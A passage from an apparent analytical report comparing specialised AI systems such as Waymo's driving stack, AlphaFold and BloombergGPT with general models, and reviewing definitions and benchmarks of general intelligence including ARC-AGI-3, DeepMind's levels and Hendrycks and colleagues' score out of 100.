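| Finding names in financial agreements | 61.0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
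| Answering questions about financial tables in several steps | 30.1 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-NeoX is an imperfect baseline because it is less than half BloombergGPT's size, but BloombergGPT also beat general models larger than itself on most of these tasks, so training on financial text evidently helped. GPT-4 then overtook BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, by more than 30 points on two of them. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may be the reason. Of the three cases, this one best fits the idea of a temporary lead. BloombergGPT stayed ahead of GPT-4 on one task, but this is weak evidence for the value of financial training, since GPT-NeoX did just as well on it.

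The last column fits the pattern less well. GPT-4 had overtaken a fairly broad financial model, but small models trained for a single task still beat it comfortably at classifying headlines and finding names. These small models were also brittle. The name-finding model scored 82.7 when trained on similar financial documents and 17.2 when trained on general ones.

These 2023 scores can't show which kind of system does best in finance today, because both large models are several generations old.

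### AlphaFold and the limits of these cases

Mathematics, programming and financial analysis suit language models because the problems and answers are text, the internet has many examples, and a model can safely take an hour to answer. To predict protein structures, by contrast, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from experimentally measured structures that biologists had collected over decades, together with the sequences of related proteins. In 2020 it won the field's main blind contest by a wide margin, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. A general chatbot of the time could not do this, because reading about proteins doesn't teach a model where each atom goes.

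AlphaFold is therefore a counter-example to the claim that ability comes mainly from broad data, though a weaker one to Sutton's argument. AlphaFold 2 had a good deal of knowledge about geometry built into its design. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, had less of this knowledge built in and could also handle DNA, RNA and small molecules. Sutton would have predicted this change, and it happened inside a specialised system. A general assistant that needs a protein structure can run AlphaFold as a tool, so it doesn't have to be able to predict the structure itself.

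Driving looks more like protein structure than like mathematics in this respect. The most useful data, such as lidar scans and recordings of how drivers steered, mostly belongs to the companies that run the cars. A driving stack also has to respond in a fraction of a second using the computer in the car, so it can't generate a thousand candidate answers and pick the best. These are reasons to expect specialised systems to keep their lead longer in driving than they did in olympiad mathematics, but they don't show that the lead will be permanent.

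### Specialised training inside general models

Models described as general can also involve specialised work. At the 2025 mathematics olympiad, Gemini beat AlphaProof's score, but Luong and Lockhart disclose that Google had given it extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. Google also provided a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and put hints about olympiad problems in the instructions. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI claimed that its own model was not specific to the olympiad and used only general-purpose techniques. That claim is hard for outsiders to check because the model was an unreleased experiment.

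A defender of the view can reply that the extra training requires few resources compared with building AlphaProof, and that the resulting model can still do other tasks, such as summarising a contract. That seems right, and it makes the comparison between the two kinds of system less clear-cut than it appears from the scores. In both mathematics and programming, developers started with a general model and then specialised it. The specialised systems that general models have replaced are mostly those built from scratch.

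Specialised training can also feed back into general models. Ficek and colleagues started from a "teacher" model rather than the ordinary version of Nemotron-3-Ultra. NVIDIA had trained the teacher by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and had already used it to distil stronger reasoning into the general model. In the terms this report began with, the teacher contributed *as training*. A driving network might not be able to do the same, because it has far less in common with a chatbot than a model that reasons in text does.

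### From Genie 3 to Waymo's simulator

The clearest example in driving of a general model supplying a specialised system is the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Genie 3 that Waymo announced in February 2026. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which records colour and brightness but not distance. The software in Waymo's cars also uses lidar, which measures distance, so a simulator that produced only video would omit one of the software's main inputs.

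Waymo solved this with what it calls specialised post-training, which taught the model to produce lidar output to match its video. The company says this transfers knowledge of the world from two-dimensional video into three-dimensional lidar.

This is useful for simulating things like an elephant, which Waymo's cars have presumably never scanned, leaving no recording of how one looks to lidar. Genie 3 may have learned from video how elephants look and move, and Waymo's training adds how solid objects generally appear to its sensors. Together, these let the simulator generate an elephant-shaped cloud of lidar points, which Waymo published as an interactive display.

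The same ability lets Waymo's simulator turn other people's phone or dashboard camera videos into scenes as a Waymo car would sense them, including lidar. Waymo shows this with drives in Norway and Death Valley. An engineer can pick a particular clip and run the driving software in the simulated version.

Engineers can change a simulated scene by describing the change in words, such as snow or nightfall, by rearranging the road, the traffic signals and the other vehicles, or by making the car take a different route from the one it took. New routes are hard for simulators that reconstruct a scene from recordings, because they have nothing to show once the car leaves the recorded path. Waymo says its model stays realistic there because it generates what the cameras did not record. Waymo has also built a more efficient version of the model for long scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow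 lane.

Waymo published no figures for any of this, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that it published no independent evaluations either. The rarest scenes are also the hardest to verify, because engineers can compare a simulated rainy street with a real one but have no real lidar scan of a tornado. If such a scene is wrong but looks plausible, the driving software could learn to respond to something that would never happen.

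Waymo also uses general models outside the simulator. *Behind the Innovation* had already described models that combine the company's driving experience with the "world knowledge" of language and vision-language models, and Waymo's research model EMMA and a Gemini-trained part of its driving software take the same approach. General models supply Waymo but haven't overtaken it. Genie 3 can't drive a car, Waymo had to supply the lidar training, and a specialised system still chooses the car's actions.

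### Whether a driving model has supplied a general one

In a case of transfer in the other direction, a driving model or a driving company's data would make a general model better at something other than driving. Waymo's announcement isn't such a case, because it describes knowledge moving from Genie 3 into the simulator and doesn't mention any moving back. Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google DeepMind, so there is no obvious obstacle to transfer from Waymo to DeepMind. If DeepMind trained a later Genie on Waymo's recordings, driving would have contributed to a general model in the way that Musk expects for robots.

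Tesla's simulator is closer to a general model, since it also generates video for the Optimus robot, but it is still far from one because it is built for one company's cars and robots.

A convincing test would compare two copies of the same general model, one trained further on driving recordings and the other on an equal amount of ordinary video. If the first became better at an unrelated task, for example predicting how a stack of boxes will fall, the driving data would have added something that other video lacks. If both improved equally, a general model could use other video instead.

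## The view that generality is the wrong goal

The two views so far differ on where ability comes from, but greater generality is progress under both. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that generality is a bad target. They think human intelligence is itself specialised, which makes AGI a confused idea, and that developers should aim for systems that learn useful tasks quickly and eventually do them better than people can. By that standard, a driving stack does not need to learn anything other than driving.

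Yann LeCun, one of the four authors, had already objected to the term AGI when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. According to Columbia Engineering, he said in a talk that he hated the term because "Humans are highly specialized", and suggested "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead.

### Whether humans are general

People who call humans general may mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as walk, plan and recognise objects, or that people can train for almost any job, from plumbing to medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues think the claim is circular in both senses, because people who make it define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans have it.

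The main example Goldfeder and colleagues give is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, so the researchers say he is good at chess only by comparison with other people. Some animals also navigate by echoes far better than people can. Goldfeder and colleagues think that evolution made us excellent at what mattered for survival, and that we don't notice the tasks we can't do.

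The chess example shows that human ability has limits. It is weaker evidence that human ability is narrow, because someone can be mediocre at a huge number of things and still be general in the ordinary sense.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that existing definitions of AGI are inconsistent, impossible to achieve or impossible to measure. They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), defined as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills, because nobody could finish testing every skill separately.

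This goal is broader than the word "specialised" suggests. "Any task humans can do" includes as many tasks as most definitions of AGI, and exceeding humans at all of them is a higher standard than matching them. However, an SAI system only has to be able to learn each task, whereas many definitions of AGI require a system to perform them all already. Goldfeder and colleagues do not specify what makes a task useful.

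A measure of learning speed also needs a unit, because a ranking of systems could reverse depending on whether people counted calendar time or hours of experience. Tesla says its fleet can supply 500 years of driving every day. If a network needed all 500 years to learn to drive, the fleet could collect the data in a day, while a teenager might spread 50 hours of practice over several months. But the network would need almost 90,000 times as much driving as the teenager.

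Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that learn fast, so they favour self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, for example by predicting a missing part of it. They think this can provide generic knowledge that a system then specialises. They also favour world models that predict a compact description of a scene instead of every pixel, because a system that can simulate the effects of its actions can plan for a task it has never practised. Their proposal therefore allows a general model as the starting point, even though they want specialised systems at the end. Waymo developed its simulator in a similar way, by adapting Genie 3, a general world model.

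They are more critical of language models that write one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of being wrong and the model can never repair a mistake, the chance that *n* tokens are all right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a 500-token answer would be entirely right less than 1 per cent of the time. But models can check their work and repair mistakes, and OpenAI's o3 checked its own contest programs. The formula is a reason to have models check their work, but it does not by itself show that language models can't handle long tasks.

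### Limited resources, negative transfer and mixtures of experts

The simplest argument for specialisation is that resources are finite. If a developer divides a fixed amount of energy evenly among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. Goldfeder and colleagues see the same trade-off in nature, where a trait that helps an organism in one environment often puts it at a disadvantage in another.

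The argument is strongest if tasks have nothing in common. When they overlap, some of the energy spent learning one also helps with another. A network that has learned how a scene changes as a camera moves can use that knowledge in a car or a walking robot. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but they warn of negative transfer when the network has too little capacity for all the tasks or when the tasks pull its parameters in different directions. Experiments are needed to determine whether driving and, say, folding laundry share enough structure for learning them together to help.

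Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the popularity of mixture-of-experts models as evidence that even apparently general models do best by specialising internally. In these models, a small component called a router sends each piece of the input to a few of many sub-networks, the "experts". The NVIDIA programming models that use only some of their parameters at a time work this way.

However, the experts differ from specialists in the everyday sense. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a translation system whose router chose several experts from a pool of thousands for each sentence fragment. During training, the experts came to specialise in peculiar details of grammar and meaning that nobody had assigned to them. None of them could have worked as a translator alone. They learned together as parts of one network, which was a single system from the outside. Such a design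 shows that dividing work inside a model can be efficient, which is compatible with the whole model being general.

Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a system that has to fold laundry as well as proteins won't match a specialist at folding proteins "unless it internally recovers specialization". That qualification makes the prediction hard to test, because if a general model matched AlphaFold, they could say it had specialised internally. A clearer test would compare the results of a general system and a specialised one with the same computing budget, whatever their internal structure.

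Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that planning is extremely hard for computers in the worst case. A specialised planner can avoid the worst cases by limiting the situations it handles. A driving stack, for example, mostly plans short paths along a road. But a general model doesn't have to solve every planning problem a mathematician could devise either, only the ones people bring to it. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that hardness in the worst case doesn't make planning impossible in practice.

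### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published a version for search methods in 1997. By similar reasoning, every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose a program has to predict whether the pedestrian in a street scene will step into the road. It has seen the right answers for eight scenes and must predict two more. There are four possibilities: both pedestrians step out, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. If all four are equally likely, any prediction gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the last. On average the program gets one out of two, the same as tossing a coin. The eight scenes it studied don't help, because all four possibilities fit them equally well, so a program that expects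 patterns to continue would score the same on average as one that expects them to reverse.

More generally, let *f* be a problem, meaning a rule that gives the right answer for every input. Let *d* be the training examples, and let *A* and *B* be any two learning methods. If we count errors only on inputs outside *d*, then

Σ error(*A*, *f*, *d*) = Σ error(*B*, *f*, *d*),

where each sum runs over every possible *f* that fits *d*. If *A* beats *B* on some of these problems, it has to lose to *B* on others by the same total amount.

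The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, but almost all of them are useless. If a scene consists of ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible scenes and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for labelling them, a number with 309 digits. Under nearly all of those rules, the labels look random, and the label of one scene doesn't help you predict the label of another that is almost identical. But on real streets, pedestrians who behave similarly in similar places tend to do similar things next. A program that assumes this will beat one that doesn't on the problems that actually come up, though it will lose on random-looking rules that nobody needs to learn.

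Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a learner needs assumptions about its problems, but the theorem doesn't require those assumptions to be narrow. A self-driving car and a laundry robot can both benefit from assuming that an object still exists when hidden, and one network could use this assumption for both jobs. The theorem also doesn't favour specialists, because a method designed for driving and a general one have the same average performance over all possible problems.

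The theorem counts against any definition of AGI that demands the best performance on every computable problem, which is one of the targets of Goldfeder and colleagues. But it gives no reason to prefer a driving specialist to a system that drives, cooks and does accounts. Their argument about limited energy is separate from the theorem, although they present it as another way of framing it, because the tie would remain even with unlimited energy. The energy argument suits their purpose better because it applies to real tasks.

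### Domain knowledge and domain specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues say they agree with Sutton's bitter lesson, although it might seem to contradict their argument. They distinguish domain knowledge, which engineers build into a system, from domain specialisation, which means limiting what the system works on. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein structures, but they think such a system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

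The distinction between built-in domain knowledge and specialisation is sound. A hand-written rule about who goes first at a junction is domain knowledge, but a driving network that learned the same behaviour from recordings might contain no such rule and still be completely specialised.

Specialised systems don't always do better than general ones. General models overtook them in olympiad mathematics and on most of the financial tasks, although small models trained for a single task kept their lead on two of those. These results, and NVIDIA's gains from specialising a small programming model, suggest that specialising helps most when the developer starts from a general model or has to keep the finished system small. Waymo meets the first condition by using Gemini, and self-driving systems meet the second because they have to run on a car's onboard computer.

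### LeCun, Hassabis and Musk

LeCun's argument had caused a public dispute before the paper came out. In December 2025, he said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said humans are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

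Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis made the weaker claim that a general system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any calculation someone can spell out step by step. He accepted that any real, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning.

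Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they aren't confusing the two, because they think humans have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, its limited memory, time and attention allow it to handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides use standards that do little to show whether a system is generally intelligent. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. Counting all possible problems sets the standard too high, since most of them look random and every conceivable system fails at nearly all of them. It would be more useful to ask how many problems a system can learn to solve from among those people actually face, and how quickly.

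Hassabis's better argument was about human inventions. He found it amazing that humans came up with chess at all, let alone science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. People also wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. These inventions are hard to reconcile with the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle. Aircraft design probably does rely on older abilities, such as spatial reasoning and planning, but if a few old abilities can be used to design something as new as a jet airliner, they are general in roughly the sense Hassabis intended.

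Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about today's language models than about the word "general". Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both said these models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. The Decoder reports that LeCun has also suggested that language models aren't intelligent at all, because intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. That test would be hard to apply to a driving stack, such as the one in the Tesla that braked for a spinning car, because outsiders rarely know what was in its training data.

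### Drexler's AI services

Specialised systems might do everything people want from AGI if enough of them worked together. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called this idea Comprehensive AI Services. A service is anything an AI system does for a user or for another system, such as translating a document. Over time the services would cover more tasks, including developing new services.

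Drexler's argument assumes that progress in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including those that make up AI research. New specialists would then appear faster and faster, and no single system would need to have all their abilities. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides from a January workshop, Drexler (2019) wrote that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI, for "general".

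Each task would also need to be matched to the right service. Neural networks often represent an image or a sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers, and give similar things similar vectors. Drexler suggested doing the same for tasks and services, so that each task goes to the service with the nearest vector. Each service would cover a region of the space of possible tasks, with broader services covering larger regions. A task that fell in a gap between regions would go to a service that adapts existing systems or builds new ones, which would take longer.

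Drexler thought it implausible that developers would get both witty conversation and skilful driving by training one undifferentiated system. He preferred to link separate parts for handling vehicle dynamics, interpreting the scene, predicting what people on the road will do and talking to passengers. Separate parts could also learn in more places. Children chasing balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a part that predicts people's behaviour should learn from both.

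That is a good argument against training a system only on driving, but it also favours general models, which learn from playgrounds, roads and much else at once. In 2019 Drexler used translation as an example of a service, but one language model can now translate, summarise and write code. Waymo's research model EMMA adapts Gemini to output a path for a car. Drexler's scheme can accommodate such models as services that each cover many tasks, but the more tasks each service covers, the less the scheme depends on specialists.

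### Societies of specialists

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer version in which the specialists are small language models, each expert in one field. Another small model, the orchestrator, splits up the user's question and sends the parts to the right experts. A question about a new drug might go to one model for law and another for biochemistry, which would then reconcile their outputs. Only the experts needed for a question would run, so Belova and colleagues expect the system to use far less energy than one giant model. They think a growing library of experts could approach the breadth of AGI and make a single giant model unnecessary.

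Belova and colleagues disagree with Goldfeder and colleagues about domain knowledge. They want to give each expert an explicit structure for its field, such as a graph linking diseases to symptoms and treatments, and to generate training material from that structure. They cite an off-road driving system that combined a neural network with equations for physical conservation laws and performed very well with less training and fewer parameters. Sutton would expect the benefit of such built-in structure to be temporary.

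Belova and colleagues count AlphaGo and AlphaFold among the successes of specialisation, but say such success depends on a clear target and a reliable way to check results. Driving only partly meets these conditions. The actions are easy to specify and a collision is easy to detect, but it is harder to score whether a car was too hesitant at a junction or left a cyclist enough room.

### Whether a set of specialists would be general

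If "general" refers to the range of tasks a system performs, a large enough set of specialists would qualify, even if their abilities are in separate networks. Such a set could, for example, draft a contract, predict a protein structure and drive someone home.

If "general" means able to learn new tasks, a fixed set of specialised systems would fail at any task that none of its members could do. Drexler's version avoids this by including a service that builds new services, and he says that automated service development is general intelligence. Most of the generality would then come from that service. In the society that Belova and colleagues describe, much of it would come from the orchestrator, which they themselves call general-purpose. The orchestrator has to understand a question from any field well enough to divide it up, and ideally to notice when an expert's answer makes no sense.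 The harder that job is, the more the orchestrator will have to resemble the general model it is supposed to replace.

Both proposals compare their specialists to people who divide up work, and Drexler notes that companies can do things no individual could. But a company's specialists also have general intelligence. An accountant can read a memo from the chemist, notice that something is missing and learn part of the chemist's job if she has to. AlphaFold could not do the same for a driving stack, so the orchestrator of an AI society would have to do more than a company's managers do.

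A driving stack could still be a useful member of a group of specialised systems run by an orchestrator. The orchestrator could give it a destination but couldn't approve each turn of the wheel, because the stack has to react in a fraction of a second. Waymo's stack already divides work this way on a small scale, with a vision-language model sending warnings while other parts steer.

Adding the stack would let the society drive, so the stack would contribute as a component. It wouldn't help the society learn to cook or file a tax return any faster. It could contribute more if the builder reused part of it, for example by putting the part that predicts pedestrians in a delivery robot. Drexler regards such reuse as a powerful form of transfer, but the part must work outside the car.

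## How definitions of generality rate a driving system and a language model

An easy way to compare researchers' many definitions of general intelligence is to apply each one to the same two systems, a robotaxi's driving stack and a language model that reads and writes only text. Most leading models now handle images and sound too, but a text-only model makes it easier to see how much a definition depends on the kinds of input and output a system has.

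None of the definitions below counts the driving stack as general. They differ on whether the ability to drive counts towards generality at all, and whether a system can be general without sight, hearing or a body.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula gives an agent *π* the score

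Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. An agent is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

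Under the no-free-lunch theorem, all agents score the same on average when every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter instead give more weight to environments with short descriptions. These environments tend to contain patterns, so an agent that finds patterns gets a higher score.

The weights also make driving count for almost nothing. Suppose the shortest program that simulates a city street, with its pedestrians and traffic lights, takes a million bits, which is probably far too few. Driving through that street perfectly would then add at most 2^(−1,000,000) to the score, a number with about 301,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. A conversation with a person is hardly simpler to simulate, so conversations add almost nothing to a language model's score either. Nearly all of the score comes from tiny environments, such as guessing the next symbol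 in a repeating sequence. A language model can handle many of these if someone writes them out as text, but a driving stack can't because they look nothing like a road.

The formula represents observations and actions as symbols, so it doesn't require any particular modality. Moving a simulated robot arm counts in the same way as printing a word.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that turning their definition into a test would be difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues' objection about finite resources rules out a perfect score, but the formula has no pass mark, so in principle it could still rank two imperfect systems.

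### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher, based his definition on learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks. Efficiency depends on what the system knew beforehand (its priors), how much it practised (its experience) and how far the test differs from the practice (the generalisation difficulty). For a given level of skill, and leaving out some detail, a task contributes

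generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

A system that masters a task after two examples is therefore more intelligent than one that needs two million. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a driving stack may drive very well and still be a poor learner if it needed thousands of times as much practice as a teenager. A right answer also may not show that a system has acquired a skill, so *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether models that solve one of Chollet's puzzles can apply the same rule to closely related ones.

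The current test of Chollet's definition is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two finished it on their first attempt.

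The score for each level compares the AI with a fairly good human player. If the human needs *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)², with a limited bonus for beating the human. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human takes 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and thinking between moves does not affect the score. The foundation was inspired by a measure of robot navigation. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) explains that this measure gives a robot more credit the closer its route is to the shortest one.

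When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model: 62.7 per cent with the software the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9 per cent with software that includes OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

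By the higher figure, Astra learns these games about as efficiently as people do. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, which is consistent with its definition, because games on a grid are a small sample of the skills people can acquire. It is also debatable whether OpenAI's features are part of the system under test. In the paper, the foundation had warned that the software around a model, called a harness, can contain much of its designers' intelligence. One hand-built harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent and left it at 0 on another. The foundation therefore tries to keep systems specially prepared for the games off its official leaderboard.

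By the same reasoning, a driving stack's skill at driving is weak evidence of its intelligence, since engineers prepared the stack for that task. The stack would score zero on ARC-AGI-3 because it has no way to read the grid or press the keys. A text-only language model can play because a program can write out the grid as 4,096 numbers.

The foundation's definition includes physical skills such as driving, since people can learn them, but the foundation's test leaves them out. Its games are designed to wait for the player to move so that they test reasoning instead of reflexes, whereas traffic keeps moving while a car computes its next action. A fairer test of the stack under Chollet's definition would compare how much practice it and a licensed driver each need to operate a forklift.

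### DeepMind's levels and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's degrees

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates performance and generality separately. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the scheme to the car industry's levels of driving automation, which describe how much of the driving a car does itself.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the levels of performance. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, a "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues also divide systems into narrow ones, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical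 tasks, including learning new skills.

Morris and colleagues class AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a narrow Virtuoso. The driving stack would also be narrow, even if its driving were superhuman. Its performance level would depend on how someone ranked drivers, for example by crashes per mile or by how often they get stuck. Morris and colleagues classed the language models of the time as Emerging AGI, and a text-only model can qualify because they don't require any other modality. They think physical ability makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI.

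The division into narrow and general is coarse. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle category, "broad", for systems that do diverse tasks in several domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five degrees of generality, which Lassiter and Bent note depend on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. On this scale, the driving stack would be near the bottom and the language model well above it. A finer scale is more useful for judging claims such as Wayve's, because a model that learned to drive cars, lorries and delivery robots might move up a degree but would still be narrow in DeepMind's scheme.

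Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's degrees of generality don't require a particular modality either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's power to affect its surroundings separately, as "efficacy", so a robotaxi's ability to act in the physical world counts towards its efficacy and doesn't make it more general. That seems right, because a remote-controlled crane has large physical effects but no generality.

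DeepMind's scheme has no fixed list of tasks, so whether a model reaches the median on "most" tasks depends on which tasks someone counts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the scheme, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities an AGI should be able to match. It argues that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare AI robustly with people. Because the taxonomy covers cognition, controlling a car would presumably count only through the perception and decisions behind it. Comparing systems with people on each ability would also show where a language model falls short, which a single label such as "Emerging" does not show.

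### Hendrycks and colleagues' score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition with the most detailed scoring. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits this into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 is AGI.

The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of statistical analysis of test results. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities and built their ten from the rest. They left out touch and motor skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators.

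The table shows how many points depend on sight or hearing, together with the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models.

| Ability (10 points each) | Points a text-only model can't earn | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 2 | 0 | 7 |
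| Working memory | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 27 | 57 |

A text-only model can't earn the 10 points for vision, the 10 for hearing or 8 of the 10 for working memory. Of those 8, 4 are for remembering and manipulating images or video, 2 for sounds and 2 for combining different kinds of input. It also can't earn 4 points from individual tests in other categories: 2 for reasoning puzzles shown as pictures, 1 for recalling a film two days later and 1 for quickly naming objects on a screen. A text-only model could therefore score at most 68 out of 100, and it might lose a few more points on tests that mix text with images or sound, such as those on popular culture.

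GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and 12 of them came from vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that need images or several kinds of input. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* lists support for images and audio among GPT-5's main improvements, along with mathematics and the ability to handle much more text at once. The largest gain in a single ability, though, was 7 points for reasoning. Under this definition, a model that gains vision or hearing counts as more general even if it gets no better at anything it could already do.

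The driving stack would score close to zero, mainly because it can't take the tests. It reacts quickly and tracks its location, but it can't receive a question such as whether the stove is to the left of someone facing the kitchen window. A grader who adapted the tests to the stack might give it a few points for reaction time and location tracking.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't require a body, and a model can pass their test of pointing speed with a virtual mouse. A test of intelligence can reasonably ignore the strength of a motor, but deciding when to merge into traffic is mental work. Their tests cover some of the understanding behind such decisions. A model must recognise videos of physically impossible events, choose the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, and work out from a video where things are in a room. Those tests affect at most 5 points: 2 for perception, 2 for visual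 reasoning and 1 for spatial memory. Even if recordings of driving taught a general model everything it needed to pass them, its score would rise by at most 5 points.

These numbers depend on the equal weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend reporting the score for each ability because the total can mislead. A system with 90 points and no long-term memory, for example, would be badly impaired. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, describes the fixed list of abilities as an advantage because a developer can't quietly narrow it after seeing how a system performs. But it also notes that the definition treats breadth as coverage of all ten areas and doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to unfamiliar conditions, which is the main thing Chollet wanted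 to measure.

### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't name any modality, so what a system has to perceive and do depends on which jobs count as "work". If manual jobs count, so does physical action, and a text-only model can replace an author but not a bricklayer or a bus driver. If only computer work counts, the model still can't do the parts of a job that involve photographs, drawings or phone calls.

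Driving counts most directly under OpenAI's definition, because people are paid to drive and a stack that drives better than they do can do part of the work the definition covers. A robotaxi is arguably also more autonomous than a chatbot that acts only when prompted. But driving is one occupation, and the definition requires most of them. The plural "systems" in the definition leaves open whether a large set of specialised systems, including a driving stack, could meet it together.

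Goldfeder and colleagues consider the definition impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing. Hendrycks and colleagues object to confusing intelligence with economic value, since a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. They use "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A company could therefore reach AGI under their definition while people still did much of the world's manual work.

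### Metaculus's two questions

Forecasters need definitions precise enough to tell whether an event has happened. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two well-known questions about when general AI will arrive. The forecasts in this table come from its list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026, when each question had roughly 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
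|---|---|---|
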